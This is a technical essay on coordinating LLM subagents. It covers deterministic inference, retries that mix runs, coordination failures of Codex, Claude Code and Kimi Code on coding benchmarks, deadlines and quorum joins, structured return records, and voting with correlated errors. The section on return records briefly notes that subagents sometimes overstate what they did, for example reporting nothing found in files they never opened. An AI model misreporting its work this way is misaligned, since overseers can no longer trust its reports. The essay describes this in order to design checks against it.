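Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the adding routines to use the same grouping for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. With them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, and the batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 after some tuning. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode based on this work for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM, another such program, also has a deterministic mode.

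These modes are slow because they give up the fastest grouping for each batch size. Several designs from 2026 recover much of the speed:

- Gond and colleagues let the server generate text in the ordinary way, then recompute it in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the server goes back to that point and continues from the recomputed version.
- Zhao and colleagues process each prompt by itself, then fill every batch with dummy entries up to the same size while the server generates the answers.
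- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, keep the fast routines but fix the choice among them before the server starts.

| Measured by | Existing deterministic mode | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Gond and colleagues, with one of 11 requests needing repeatable text | 415 tokens per second, down from 931 | 911 tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% less throughput than standard | 15% to 324% more throughput than the existing mode |
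| Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token | 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token |

The three rows cover different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the designs. But they suggest that speed is becoming a weaker reason to accept this kind of variation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, also describes batch-invariant routines with "minimal performance overhead".

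The existing modes also have gaps. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang, each in two configurations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced different scores for the same text in some tests of each kind, including tests in which the server reused stored work from an earlier request. Those reuse tests matter for agents because each step of an agent's loop sends the server a conversation it has mostly processed before. A difference in scores does not always change the text a model generates, and Qin and colleagues do not treat every mismatch as a bug.

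Even a complete guarantee covers only one setup. Zhao and colleagues prove theirs for a fixed model, hardware, software version and division of the model among processors. A team running an open-weight model on its own servers can control those conditions, but users of closed models generally cannot. Users also cannot set the temperature of the reasoning models that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

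### When a retry mixes two runs

Engineers faced a related problem long before language models. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes a system Google built to process large data sets on thousands of ordinary computers. Each map task processes a piece of the input, and reduce tasks combine the results. When a computer fails, the system reruns its map tasks on other computers, including the finished ones, because their output was on the failed computer's disk.

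If the map and reduce functions are deterministic, Dean and Ghemawat guarantee the same output as a sequential run with no failures. If the functions are nondeterministic, they guarantee only that each reduce task's output matches that of some sequential run. The outputs of two reduce tasks may match different runs, which can happen when one task reads the output of a map task's first execution and the other reads the output of its second.

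The same thing can happen with subagents. Suppose a main agent has to report a company's profit for 2025. A scoping subagent first decides whether "2025" means the calendar year or the company's fiscal year. Two more subagents then work in parallel, one finding the revenue and the other the costs, and the main agent subtracts.

In the first run, the scoping subagent picks the calendar year and the revenue subagent returns $120 million, but the cost subagent crashes. The software did not save the scoping decision, so it reruns the scoping subagent before restarting the cost subagent, and this time the scoping subagent picks the fiscal year.

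| | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequential run that picks the calendar year | $120 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| Any sequential run that picks the fiscal year | $100 million | $80 million | $20 million |
| Calendar-year revenue, fiscal-year costs after the retry | $120 million | $80 million | $40 million |

A sequential run never produces the $40 million profit, because it makes the scoping decision only once. Each subagent returned a correct figure for the period it was given, and neither reported an error. If the scoping subagent picks the calendar year with probability p, a rerun will choose a different period from the original run with probability 2p(1 − p). Even for a fairly consistent subagent, with p = 0.9, that is an 18% chance of a mismatch.

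MapReduce also uses re-execution to save time. Near the end of a job, it starts second copies of the tasks still running and accepts whichever copy finishes first. Without these copies, a large sort took 44% longer. Accepting the first result is harmless when both copies return the same one. With subagents, it has the same weakness as Java's first-success join, because the fastest copy may have checked less.

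### What a few runs can show

A failure that does not recur is not necessarily fixed. A fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five reruns. Repeated success can also mislead, since an agent that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Lyu and colleagues found an average difference of about 7 points between two runs of the same setup, which can reverse a comparison. They compared subagents with a single agent twice, using GPT-5.6 Sol on the 30 random ProgramBench tasks. On 10 of those tasks, the setup that scored higher in the first comparison scored lower in the second, so a user who tried each setup once on one of them could have concluded that either was better.

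A rough calculation shows how many runs a fair comparison needs. If the scores on each task follow a bell curve, an average difference of 7 points between runs of the same setup corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.2 points for one run, and about 8.8 points for the difference between one run of each setup. Averaging over 30 tasks reduces the standard error to 1.6 points, which is still more than the 1.2-point gain that Lyu and colleagues measured. Reducing the standard error to half the gain would take about seven runs of each setup on every task, or about $5,000 at their average costs. By the same standard, detecting a 5-point gain on a single task would take about 12 runs of each setup.

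Rabanser and colleagues studied consistency across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and from τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests such as refunds. They used 26 τ-bench tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. For each task, they computed

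(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail, so the measure describes repeatability and not quality.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task, but they did not test this. Because the reasoning models ran at their default settings, some of the variation may come from ordinary sampling.

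Consistency matters at a join because systems with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose a partition has ten parts and subagents succeed on 80% of them on average. If eight parts always succeed and two always fail, every merged result is wrong in the same two places, which a designer can find and fix. If each part succeeds 80% of the time independently, about 11% of merged results are fully correct, and the errors appear in different places from run to run. Retrying a part can help only in the second system. A designer can tell the two systems apart by running the same fork several times.

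### Remedies and their limits

The simplest fix for the profit example is to save the scoping decision when the main agent accepts it and give the saved copy to every branch, including any that restarts. A retry can then change only that branch's own answer. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records every model call so that developers can replay a run to look for faults. Developers can also use a saved reply in a test to check that the surrounding program handles it correctly.

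Saved results can be wrong or go out of date, and reusing them spreads the error to every branch that uses them. The record needs to include the brief, the model version and the date of any web page, so that the software can detect when to run the step again. If a saved decision is wrong, every branch that used it has to run again. Replaying a record also doesn't show how the model would respond to a different brief.

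A partition already requires putting shared decisions in every brief, and doing so also removes some of these dependencies. If both briefs specify "calendar year 2025", there is no scoping step to rerun. This works only for decisions that someone anticipated. As a safeguard that would have caught the $40 million error, each subagent can return the period along with its figure, and a program can block the subtraction if the periods differ.

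Ordinary code can also control which steps run and in what order. Qi and colleagues give the example of summarizing eight web pages. If a model decides after each page what to do next, it may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. A loop in a program visits each page exactly once and calls the model only to write the summaries. They point out that when the model decides whether to retry, that decision is random too.

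The argument for having code direct the work is strong when the steps are known in advance, but the experiment by Qi and colleagues supports it less directly. Their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, within 15 steps. The same model's success rate on the public leaderboard was 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two agents may have differed in other ways, and success rates do not measure how much results vary between runs. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better choice to direct open-ended research, where the steps are not known in advance. Using code to direct the work also does not make the content of each summary less variable.

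Repeated runs show how much variation remains after these changes. These measurements eventually go out of date because the tools and data around an agent keep changing, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the same tests over time.

### When variation is worth keeping

Repeatable results can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of deterministic inference does not require correct output. A subagent that misses the note "in thousands" will miss it every time if its model, brief and server are all fixed. Different results can also both be right. The two birthplaces in the Feynman test do not conflict, because Queens is part of New York City, so determinism removed a difference that most readers would not care about. Other differences do matter. Xin and colleagues found that a change in server load alone changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school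 mathematics problems.

Variation is useful when software can recognize a correct result. Suppose a subagent has a 20% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, and a test suite reliably detects a correct fix. Five independent attempts include at least one correct fix 67% of the time. If the subagent were deterministic, retrying it with the same brief would only repeat its failure, so five attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. Lyu and colleagues note that parallel agents have already worked on mathematics problems and the search for security flaws, where a correct attempt is easy to pick out.

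A designer can require deterministic output for some parts of a fork and not others. The system of Gond and colleagues lets a user turn on deterministic output for individual requests. On such a server, a main agent could use deterministic output for shared decisions and regression tests, and let subagents' outputs vary when they are looking for different solutions to one problem.

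## Keeping subagents apart and collecting what they return

Settling shared decisions before the fork removes one source of clashes, but others arise while the subagents are working or when the main agent collects their results. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* provides the most detailed evidence on these. It compared three products with subagents switched on and off, then traced what went wrong.

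### Results with and without subagents

The researchers gave 354 programming tasks to Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). Each product attempted each task once with subagents allowed and once without, under the same prompt and time limit. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800.

A hundred tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs one known fault in existing code. The rest were longer and came from RepoZero, LoopsBench, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. In RepoZero, an agent translates code from Python to JavaScript or from C to Rust, and in LoopsBench it makes a series of dependent changes to one codebase.

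| Share of tasks fully solved, with subagents / without | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (100 short tasks) | 71.0% / 71.0% | 59.0% / 83.0% | 59.0% / 77.0% |
| RepoZero (150 tasks) | 40.7% / 40.0% | 26.7% / 42.7% | 38.7% / 37.3% |
| NL2Repo (26 tasks) | 57.7% / 34.6% | 65.4% / 57.7% | 46.2% / 57.7% |
| ProgramBench (50 tasks) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
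| LoopsBench (28 longest tasks) | 25.0% / 21.4% | 21.4% / 7.1% | 25.0% / 25.0% |

On LoopsBench, all three products passed a larger share of the tests with subagents, by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points. The number of solved tasks rose from two to six for Claude Code and from six to seven for Codex, and stayed at seven for Kimi Code. On the short repairs, Claude Code solved 24 fewer tasks with subagents and Kimi Code 18 fewer. Over all 354 tasks, the declines for Claude Code and Kimi Code were statistically significant, but Codex's gain of eight tasks was not.

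Token use with subagents ranged from 1.41 times the solo level for Claude Code to 3.31 times for Codex. Runs with subagents also took longer on average than solo runs in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

The researchers report that subagents helped more on benchmarks with larger programs. Averaged over the three products, using subagents lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 points on RepoZero and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench. But nearly all of the RepoZero decline comes from Claude Code, whose pass rate fell from 64.9% to 41.5%, while the other two products' rates changed by about a point or less.

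The time limits probably affected the results too. Claude Code without subagents passed only 1.8% of the ProgramBench tests in runs averaging 39 minutes, but 90.7% in the replication by Lyu and colleagues, which used a newer model and allowed much more time. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about forks under time pressure.

### Four kinds of coordination failure

To find out what went wrong, annotators read all 1,062 runs with subagents alongside the matching solo runs. Two people labeled each run independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The annotators found 804 coordination failures in 650 runs.

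| Category | Instances | What goes wrong | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task orchestration | 229 (28.5%) | The main agent divides the work badly | Too many subagents or too much delegated work leaves no time for essential parts (154) |
| Execution governance | 233 (29.0%) | The main agent collects work at the wrong time or does not react to a failure | Subagents stop before they have finished (128) |
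| Global context management | 75 (9.3%) | Agents lack information that they need from one another | A new attempt repeats an old one without its findings (25) |
| Shared state and merging | 267 (33.2%) | Agents change files or settings that other agents are using | One agent overwrites a file that belongs to the final product (120) |

Kimi Code orchestrated its subagents poorly when it tried to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. It started 17 subagents to investigate how the original behaved, but none to write the replacement. The main agent waited for their reports instead of starting to write, and ran out of time while it was still planning. The result passed 0 of 785 tests.

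Governance failures can be less dramatic. In one translation task, a rate limit interrupted a Claude Code subagent that was looking for errors in argument handling. The main agent neither restarted it nor took over the search, and the finished program failed one of 148 tests.

The context category includes mismatches between subagents. In a file-handling library, one Kimi Code subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run produced nine failures, which the main agent had to sort out.

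Some runs with a labeled failure still passed every test, so these counts do not measure failed tasks. The annotators also did not label the solo runs the same way, so the counts can't show how many of the problems a single agent would also have had.

Shared state is the largest category, but the two most common patterns in the table are overextended delegation and subagents stopping early, with 282 instances in total. Both usually involve running out of time. Separating the subagents' files would not have prevented them.

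### Briefs and owners

A brief has to supply whatever the subagent can't already see, which varies between products. In Kimi Code, a subagent sees only the task description that the main agent passes to it and returns only its final result, according to Moonshot AI's *Agents and subagents*. Codex can also copy the main agent's conversation to a subagent. *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three settings for this: the full history, only the recent turns, or none. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that Codex passes on the full history by default.

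Copying the main agent's full history to a subagent makes the brief easier to write, but Vaughan recommends starting specialists such as reviewers with no history. A reviewer that has read the main agent's reasoning is less independent of it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that a casually created subagent can inherit the conversation it was meant to audit.

Extra history also costs money, because the model processes it again at every step. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) used recorded agent runs to calculate the savings if every subtask had carried only the earlier steps it depended on. Input tokens would have fallen by 8% in the shortest runs and 33% in the longest. Because the runs were already finished, the calculation doesn't show whether the agents would have done as well with the shorter context.

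Soldani proposes that every instruction to an agent specify the outcome, the context, the boundaries and the evidence that will show the work is done. A sample from OpenAI shows the first three in a small fork. Two subagents are each given the notes for a different software release and must use only those notes to extract the changes customers will notice and the steps needed to migrate. The main agent waits for both and labels the results by release.

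The sample also includes a sensible instruction to the main agent not to invent missing details, but it doesn't cover how a subagent should report a detail it could not find. A brief for a fork should also contain the shared decisions, a deadline and the reply format.

Every part of the task needs an owner, including the interfaces and the final assembly. In one NL2Repo run, Kimi Code had to build a library called verifiers. It assigned the parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and a mock client to five subagents, but it assigned nobody the core module that the tests depended on. The package passed no tests.

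Clear ownership worked better for justext, a library that extracts text from web pages. Eight subagents handled delivery files and checks while Kimi Code's main agent wrote the core algorithm. The main agent then combined everything before the final tests. The run with subagents took 468 seconds, compared with 734 seconds without them, and both runs passed all the tests.

If the main agent writes its plan as a list of required parts, ordinary code can check that each part appears in exactly one brief. This would catch a forgotten core module, as long as the list is complete.

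### Separate files and environments

Naming an owner for a file does not stop another agent from changing it. In one Codex run, the main agent and a subagent were working in the same output directory. After the main agent had written and built a Rust program, the subagent replaced two of the program's files with versions that used a different layout. The final program passed its test only after the main agent reconciled the two versions. Concurrent writes like this account for 62.9% of the failures that the annotators found in Codex's runs.

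The simplest protection is to let most subagents read but not write. In its current documentation, OpenAI advises starting with tasks that mainly involve reading and taking more care when several agents edit code. Codex can run a subagent in read-only mode, and Kimi Code has a built-in subagent that can explore code but not modify files. These limits are more reliable than an instruction in the brief, which Soldani describes as advisory, while a permission rule is an enforced control.

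Subagents that must write files can each work in a separate copy of the project. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* suggests this for converting many files from one language to another. Separate copies prevent subagents from overwriting each other's work before the join, but the copies must still be merged there.

Subagents working in separate copies of a project still share the rest of the computer. In a Claude Code run, two subagents both happened to use the temporary directory /tmp/t1 for their test files. One deleted and recreated it while the other was still testing, and the second continued with the wrong files without noticing. In another case, a subagent replaced the computer's shared copy of Git, the version-control program, and later commands used the altered version. To prevent such conflicts, each subagent needs its own temporary directory or its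 own container, which has a separate file system and installed programs.

When a Claude Code subagent in one of these workflows stops producing output, the software restarts it from the same prompt. The new attempt does not receive the old one's conversation, but any files the old one changed stay changed. Running the new attempt in a fresh copy of the project keeps it from building on half-finished edits, and the brief can include whatever the first attempt learned.

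### How Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code join

In Codex, the main agent regains control as soon as it starts a subagent. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* concludes from Codex's source code that results arrive one by one and that the main agent can resume work whenever one does. In a walkthrough of the code, Shi gives the example of a main agent that keeps working on a change while one subagent compares interfaces, another writes tests and a third measures speed.

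OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation appears to contradict this, since it states that Codex waits until all requested results are available and then returns a combined response. Both accounts can be correct, because the main agent can process early results and still hold back its final answer. OpenAI recommends that the prompt specify whether Codex should wait for every subagent before continuing.

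Codex delegated early but on a small scale. In runs with subagents, the first subagent started after a median of 4% of the running time, compared with 22% for Claude Code and 26% for Kimi Code. In about a quarter of all its runs, Codex created subagents that never ran in parallel with each other.

In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes a JavaScript script that performs the join. The script starts the subagents and keeps their results in variables, and the main agent receives only what the script returns. The parallel() function starts a group of subagents and waits for all of them to finish. The script is not allowed to read the clock or draw random numbers, so that it makes the same calls if it is relaunched.

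This makes recovery more orderly. If B fails after a script starts subagents A, B, C and D, a relaunch reuses A's saved result and reruns B, C and D, even if C and D had finished. Rerunning C and D may waste work, but in the earlier profit example the relaunch would take the scoping decision from the record, so that decision could not change.

A sample script in Anthropic's documentation can lose results without reporting it. The script assigns one subagent to each file to look for missing login checks. If a subagent fails, its entry in the list of results is null, and the script's last line removes every null. If 3 of 50 subagents fail, the script returns 47 reports and no record of which files went unchecked. A user can look for failures in the progress view, but the main agent may simply summarize the 47 reports. The same documentation says that the software rejects lists of more than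 4,096 items because silently cutting them short would drop work unnoticed. The sample script would be safer if it also avoided dropping work unnoticed.

Kimi Code's AgentSwarm starts one subagent for each item in a list, using the same template for all of them. The main agent waits for the whole batch to end and then receives an ordered report. According to *Mental model*, a page from an independent course on AgentSwarm, the report marks each subagent as completed, failed or aborted and includes a hint for resuming the work. The main agent can therefore see which parts are missing, as long as the batch ends while it still has time to act.

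The study can't show which of these joins is best, because each product also ran a different model.

### A two-hour timeout in a 40-minute task

Much depended on that remaining time in one ProgramBench run, where the task was to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, within 40 minutes.

1. Kimi Code's main agent examined the original program and wrote the shared code, including a reader for sequence files and a build script.
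2. After 17.5 minutes, it gave 22 commands to 20 subagents in a single batch. The briefs named the files to write and the shared interface, and told each subagent to compare its output with the original. All 20 started within 11 seconds.
3. The main agent waited for the batch. It assumed that subagents could run for two hours, although the whole task had only 22.5 minutes left.
4. Two subagents reported that they had finished, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes. The main agent was still waiting for the others and did nothing with these results.
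5. At 40 minutes, the time limit ended the other 18. Five of them had already written source files without reporting back.

The submitted program built successfully and passed 92 of 440 tests. It lacked seq, the command for transforming sequences, because the subagent responsible never wrote it.

The division of work and the briefs were reasonable, but the deadline was too late because the main agent still had to combine and test the parts. Setting aside 8 minutes for that would have meant ending the batch after 14.5 minutes, at minute 32 of the task. With an earlier deadline, the main agent could have checked the files that existed and perhaps written a simple version of seq itself, although the slow subagents would not have been any faster.

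Default settings can cause the same problem. An experimental batch tool in Codex, as OpenAI documented it, gives each subagent 30 minutes unless the user changes the limit. For a batch started at minute 17.5, that limit would also have run past the end of this task. The program that starts a batch should set the deadline by subtracting the time needed for combining, testing and any retry from the time remaining.

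### Why waiting for everyone is slow

Even with a sensible deadline, a large batch takes much longer than a typical subagent, because the slowest one determines when it ends. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that n subagents start together and that their running times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. In this distribution, most times are short and a few are very long. The expected time until the last one finishes is

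μ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets is the n-th harmonic number. It appears because the first of n subagents finishes after μ/n on average. Exponential running times are memoryless, so the other n − 1 subagents then behave as if they had just started. The next one takes another μ/(n − 1) on average, and so on until the last, which takes another μ.

For 20 subagents the sum is about 3.6. If each takes 5 minutes on average, the batch takes 18 minutes. One agent doing the same parts one after another would need 100 minutes, so the parallel version is about 5.6 times as fast, not 20 times. Waiting for the last two subagents to finish takes 7.5 of the 18 minutes.

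In the seqtk run, 22.5 minutes remained when the batch started. With an average of 5 minutes per subagent, the chance under the model that at least one would still be running when time ran out is 20%, even with no time set aside for combining the results.

Real running times are not exactly exponential. Each subagent needs some minimum time, and a busy server can slow them all down at once. If all of them take equally long, waiting for the last one adds no delay. The more their times vary, the more time a join saves by not waiting for all of them.

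### Joining before every part is ready

A join can wait for all subagents, for a set number of them, or until a deadline. Waiting for a set number is called waiting for a quorum. For the same 20 subagents with an average of 5 minutes each, the model gives these figures:

| Rule | Waiting time | Results received |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for all | 18 minutes on average, with no upper limit | 20 |
| Wait for any 18 | 10.5 minutes on average, with no upper limit | 18 |
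| Wait until a deadline | At most 10 minutes | 17.3 on average |

A quorum suits a repetition join better than a partition join. If five subagents vote on an answer and the first three agree, the last two can't change the majority. In a partition, two missing parts may make the whole result useless, for example if each part is a module that the program needs to run.

Only the deadline guarantees when the join will happen. It works even if several subagents hang, whereas a quorum of 18 would wait forever if three hung. It is often practical to join when every result is in or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first.

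The parts that arrive in time may not represent the rest. Suppose that 20 subagents each check one module for security flaws. Sixteen modules are small and take 5 minutes each to check, and two of them contain a flaw. The other four are large and take 15 minutes each, and three of them contain a flaw.

With a 10-minute deadline, the join receives only the 16 reports on small modules. Those reports identify flaws in 2 of 16 modules (12.5%), but 5 of all 20 modules (25%) are flawed. The join covers 80% of the modules but misses three of the five flawed ones. A quorum of 16 would produce the same error.

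Listing the four missing modules lets the reader work out the limits of the bias, though the bias remains. Anywhere from none to all four could have a flaw, so the true share must be between 2 and 6 out of 20, or 10% to 30%.

Before the fork, the main agent can reduce the bias by splitting large parts or giving them more time. If the software limits how many subagents run at once, the main agent should first start the parts it expects to take longest. Those estimates will sometimes be wrong, so each join needs a plan for late parts. The main agent can take over a late part, retry it, deliver the result with a visible gap, or stop the whole job.

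A retry should usually change something. In one Claude Code run, the main agent restarted stalled design work four times with the same brief. Each new subagent read the same source code and repeated the same tests without seeing the earlier findings. At the deadline, the project contained a configuration file but not the required program. Repeating an unchanged brief makes more sense after a temporary fault, such as a rate limit.

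### A return record for every brief

Joining the results under any of these plans requires knowing what happened to each part. A report in ordinary prose often leaves this unclear. "No missing login checks found" could mean that a subagent read the whole file and found no problem, or that it couldn't open the file.

A structured return record can separate these cases. Four statuses are enough for most forks:

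| Status | Meaning | What the record should also contain |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The subagent covered the whole brief and has a result | The result and the evidence for it |
| Empty finding | The subagent covered the whole brief and found nothing | What it searched or read, and how |
| Partial result | The subagent covered only some of the brief | The result so far, and lists of what it did and did not cover |
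| Failure | There is no usable result | The reason, and any files that the subagent changed |

Each record also needs to identify the brief, the run and the model, and list the sources for each claim, so that later checks can trace an error. It should also state assumptions, such as the period in the earlier profit example. If a subagent near its deadline gives a hurried guess, the record should mark the guess as a partial result, even if it is in the right format.

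Existing products provide some of this. Codex's experimental batch tool produces a table with each item's status, last error and result. If a subagent exits without reporting, the software writes an error into its row. Claude Code can require a subagent's reply to match a given structure, and fails the call if the reply is still invalid after five attempts. Its built-in research workflow also separates claims that other agents refuted from claims they could not check because of a technical fault, and lists the latter as unverified.

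Subagents sometimes overstate what they did, so software should fill in the fields it can observe, such as running time, files opened and files changed. If a subagent reports finding nothing in a file it never opened, the software can change the status to failure. Soldani recommends trusting observed evidence over an agent's closing statement, and these checks apply that advice with little overhead.

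Before the merge, the program can create a failure record for any subagent that never replied and confirm that each brief has exactly one record. Suppose a check of 20 files ends with 5 successes, 11 empty findings, 2 partial results and 2 failures. The program can add to the main agent's summary that subagents fully checked 16 files and found problems in 5 of them, and list the 4 files that still need a full check.

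## How much agreement between subagents proves

A complete set of records shows what each subagent covered, but a record marked "success" can still contain a wrong answer. Designers often try to catch such errors with a repetition join, which takes the majority answer. How well this works depends mostly on how often the subagents make the same mistake.

### Voting when errors are independent

Suppose that n subagents, where n is odd, answer a question with two possible answers. Each is wrong with probability e, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly k of them are wrong is

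C(n, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k subagents out of n. The majority is wrong if more than half of the subagents are, so its error rate, M(n), is the sum of this expression over every k greater than n/2. For five subagents that are each wrong 20% of the time, there are three cases to add:

| Wrong subagents | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512 |
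| 4 | 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.2⁵ = 0.0003 |

The total is about 5.8%. It drops to 2.0% with nine subagents and to 0.04% with 25. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument for voting in 1785. By the same argument, if each subagent is wrong more than half the time, adding subagents makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With more than two possible answers, the formula overstates the risk of error, as Anchan and Sen point out, because the wrong subagents may split their votes.

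*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for businesses that relies on this calculation. Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system breaks a task into small actions that each have one right answer, and gives every action to five subagents running on a mixture of cheap models. A program groups answers with similar meanings and picks the largest group. If the vote is contested, the system adds subagents, up to 13 in total.

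Patel and colleagues assume that errors in separate runs are independent. They justify this by citing the different random seeds and temperatures, and earlier research on sampling several lines of reasoning from one model. They also assume that when subagents err, they do not converge on the same wrong answer. For invoices, support tickets and contracts, they report that voting cut the error rate per action from 5% to 0.11% with five subagents, and to 3.4 per million with up to 13.

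These results are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the paper's appendix, the rates were calculated from the formula for independent errors, so they can't test whether the errors are independent. For 13 subagents, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4 per million, which is the Six Sigma limit. The published procedure also accepts an answer once 60% of the subagents agree. On a question with two possible answers, five subagents always reach that level, so the other eight would never vote, although the paper describes a three-to-two split as contested.

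### When every voter makes the same mistake

Anchan and Sen use a simple model of shared errors called the common-shock model. With probability ρ, all the subagents receive the same random draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise each one makes its own independent draw. A shared draw is wrong with probability e, so the majority's error rate is

ρe + (1 − ρ) × M(n)

With ρ = 0.5, the majority of the five subagents in the earlier example is wrong 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8% = 12.9% of the time. Adding subagents shrinks the second term but leaves the first at 10%.

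| Subagents, each wrong 20% of the time | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

In this model ρ is also the correlation between two subagents' errors, which researchers can measure. Patel and colleagues derive the same formula and report correlations of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 with varied temperatures, and about 0.08 between models from different families. With e = 5%, even a correlation of 0.08 gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times their target, the Six Sigma limit. They conclude that their design tolerates correlations up to about 0.99, but solving their formula for 13 subagents gives a limit of about 0.00005, so the higher figure looks like an algebra mistake.

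The model also shows that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence. If five subagents agree and their errors are independent, they are all wrong about 0.1% of the time. With ρ = 0.5, a unanimous answer is wrong 15% of the time, only slightly better than a single subagent's 20% error rate. A four-to-one majority is wrong only 1.5% of the time, because the subagents can disagree only if they did not share a draw. Real errors are less sharply divided between shared and independent, and unanimous answers are usually more accurate than split ones.

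A measured correlation doesn't determine how well voting works, because the same correlation can come from different patterns of error. In each row below, every subagent is wrong on 20% of questions and the correlation between two subagents is 0.25:

| Pattern of errors | Majority error with very many subagents |
|---|---|
| Half the questions are hard, and each subagent is wrong on 40% of those. The rest are easy. | 0% |
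| The common-shock model | 5% |
| A fifth of the questions are traps, and each subagent is wrong on 60% of those. On the rest it is wrong 10% of the time. | 20% |

In the last row, voting does not help in the long run because the majority settles on the wrong answer to every trap question. To find out how much voting would help, a team therefore has to grade the majority's answers on some typical questions.

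### How alike several runs of one model are

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which agents running on the same model made similar choices. In an early version of a test in which agents built a game together, 18 of 30 agents named their branch, a separate line of work in the code repository, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

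None of these tasks had a right answer, so the experiments can't be used to estimate ρ. But they do show that agents' outputs still have a lot in common when the agents run in separate conversations with random sampling. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more because their contexts will differ. But subagents in a repetition join usually receive the same brief, so their conditions are close to those of the experiments.

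Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often repeated answers are correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate course wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each of their questions. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, but was wrong only 36% of the time when it did.

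Both models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on these questions, so the percentages are out of date. The result is still a reason not to count 50 identical answers as 50 confirmations. Ding found that agreement weakly predicted correctness for every model and benchmark tested.

### Errors shared by different models

Subagents on different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the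 time.

This also affected voting on the Colombian benchmark. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best and the weaker models also voted.

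Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If n voters have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

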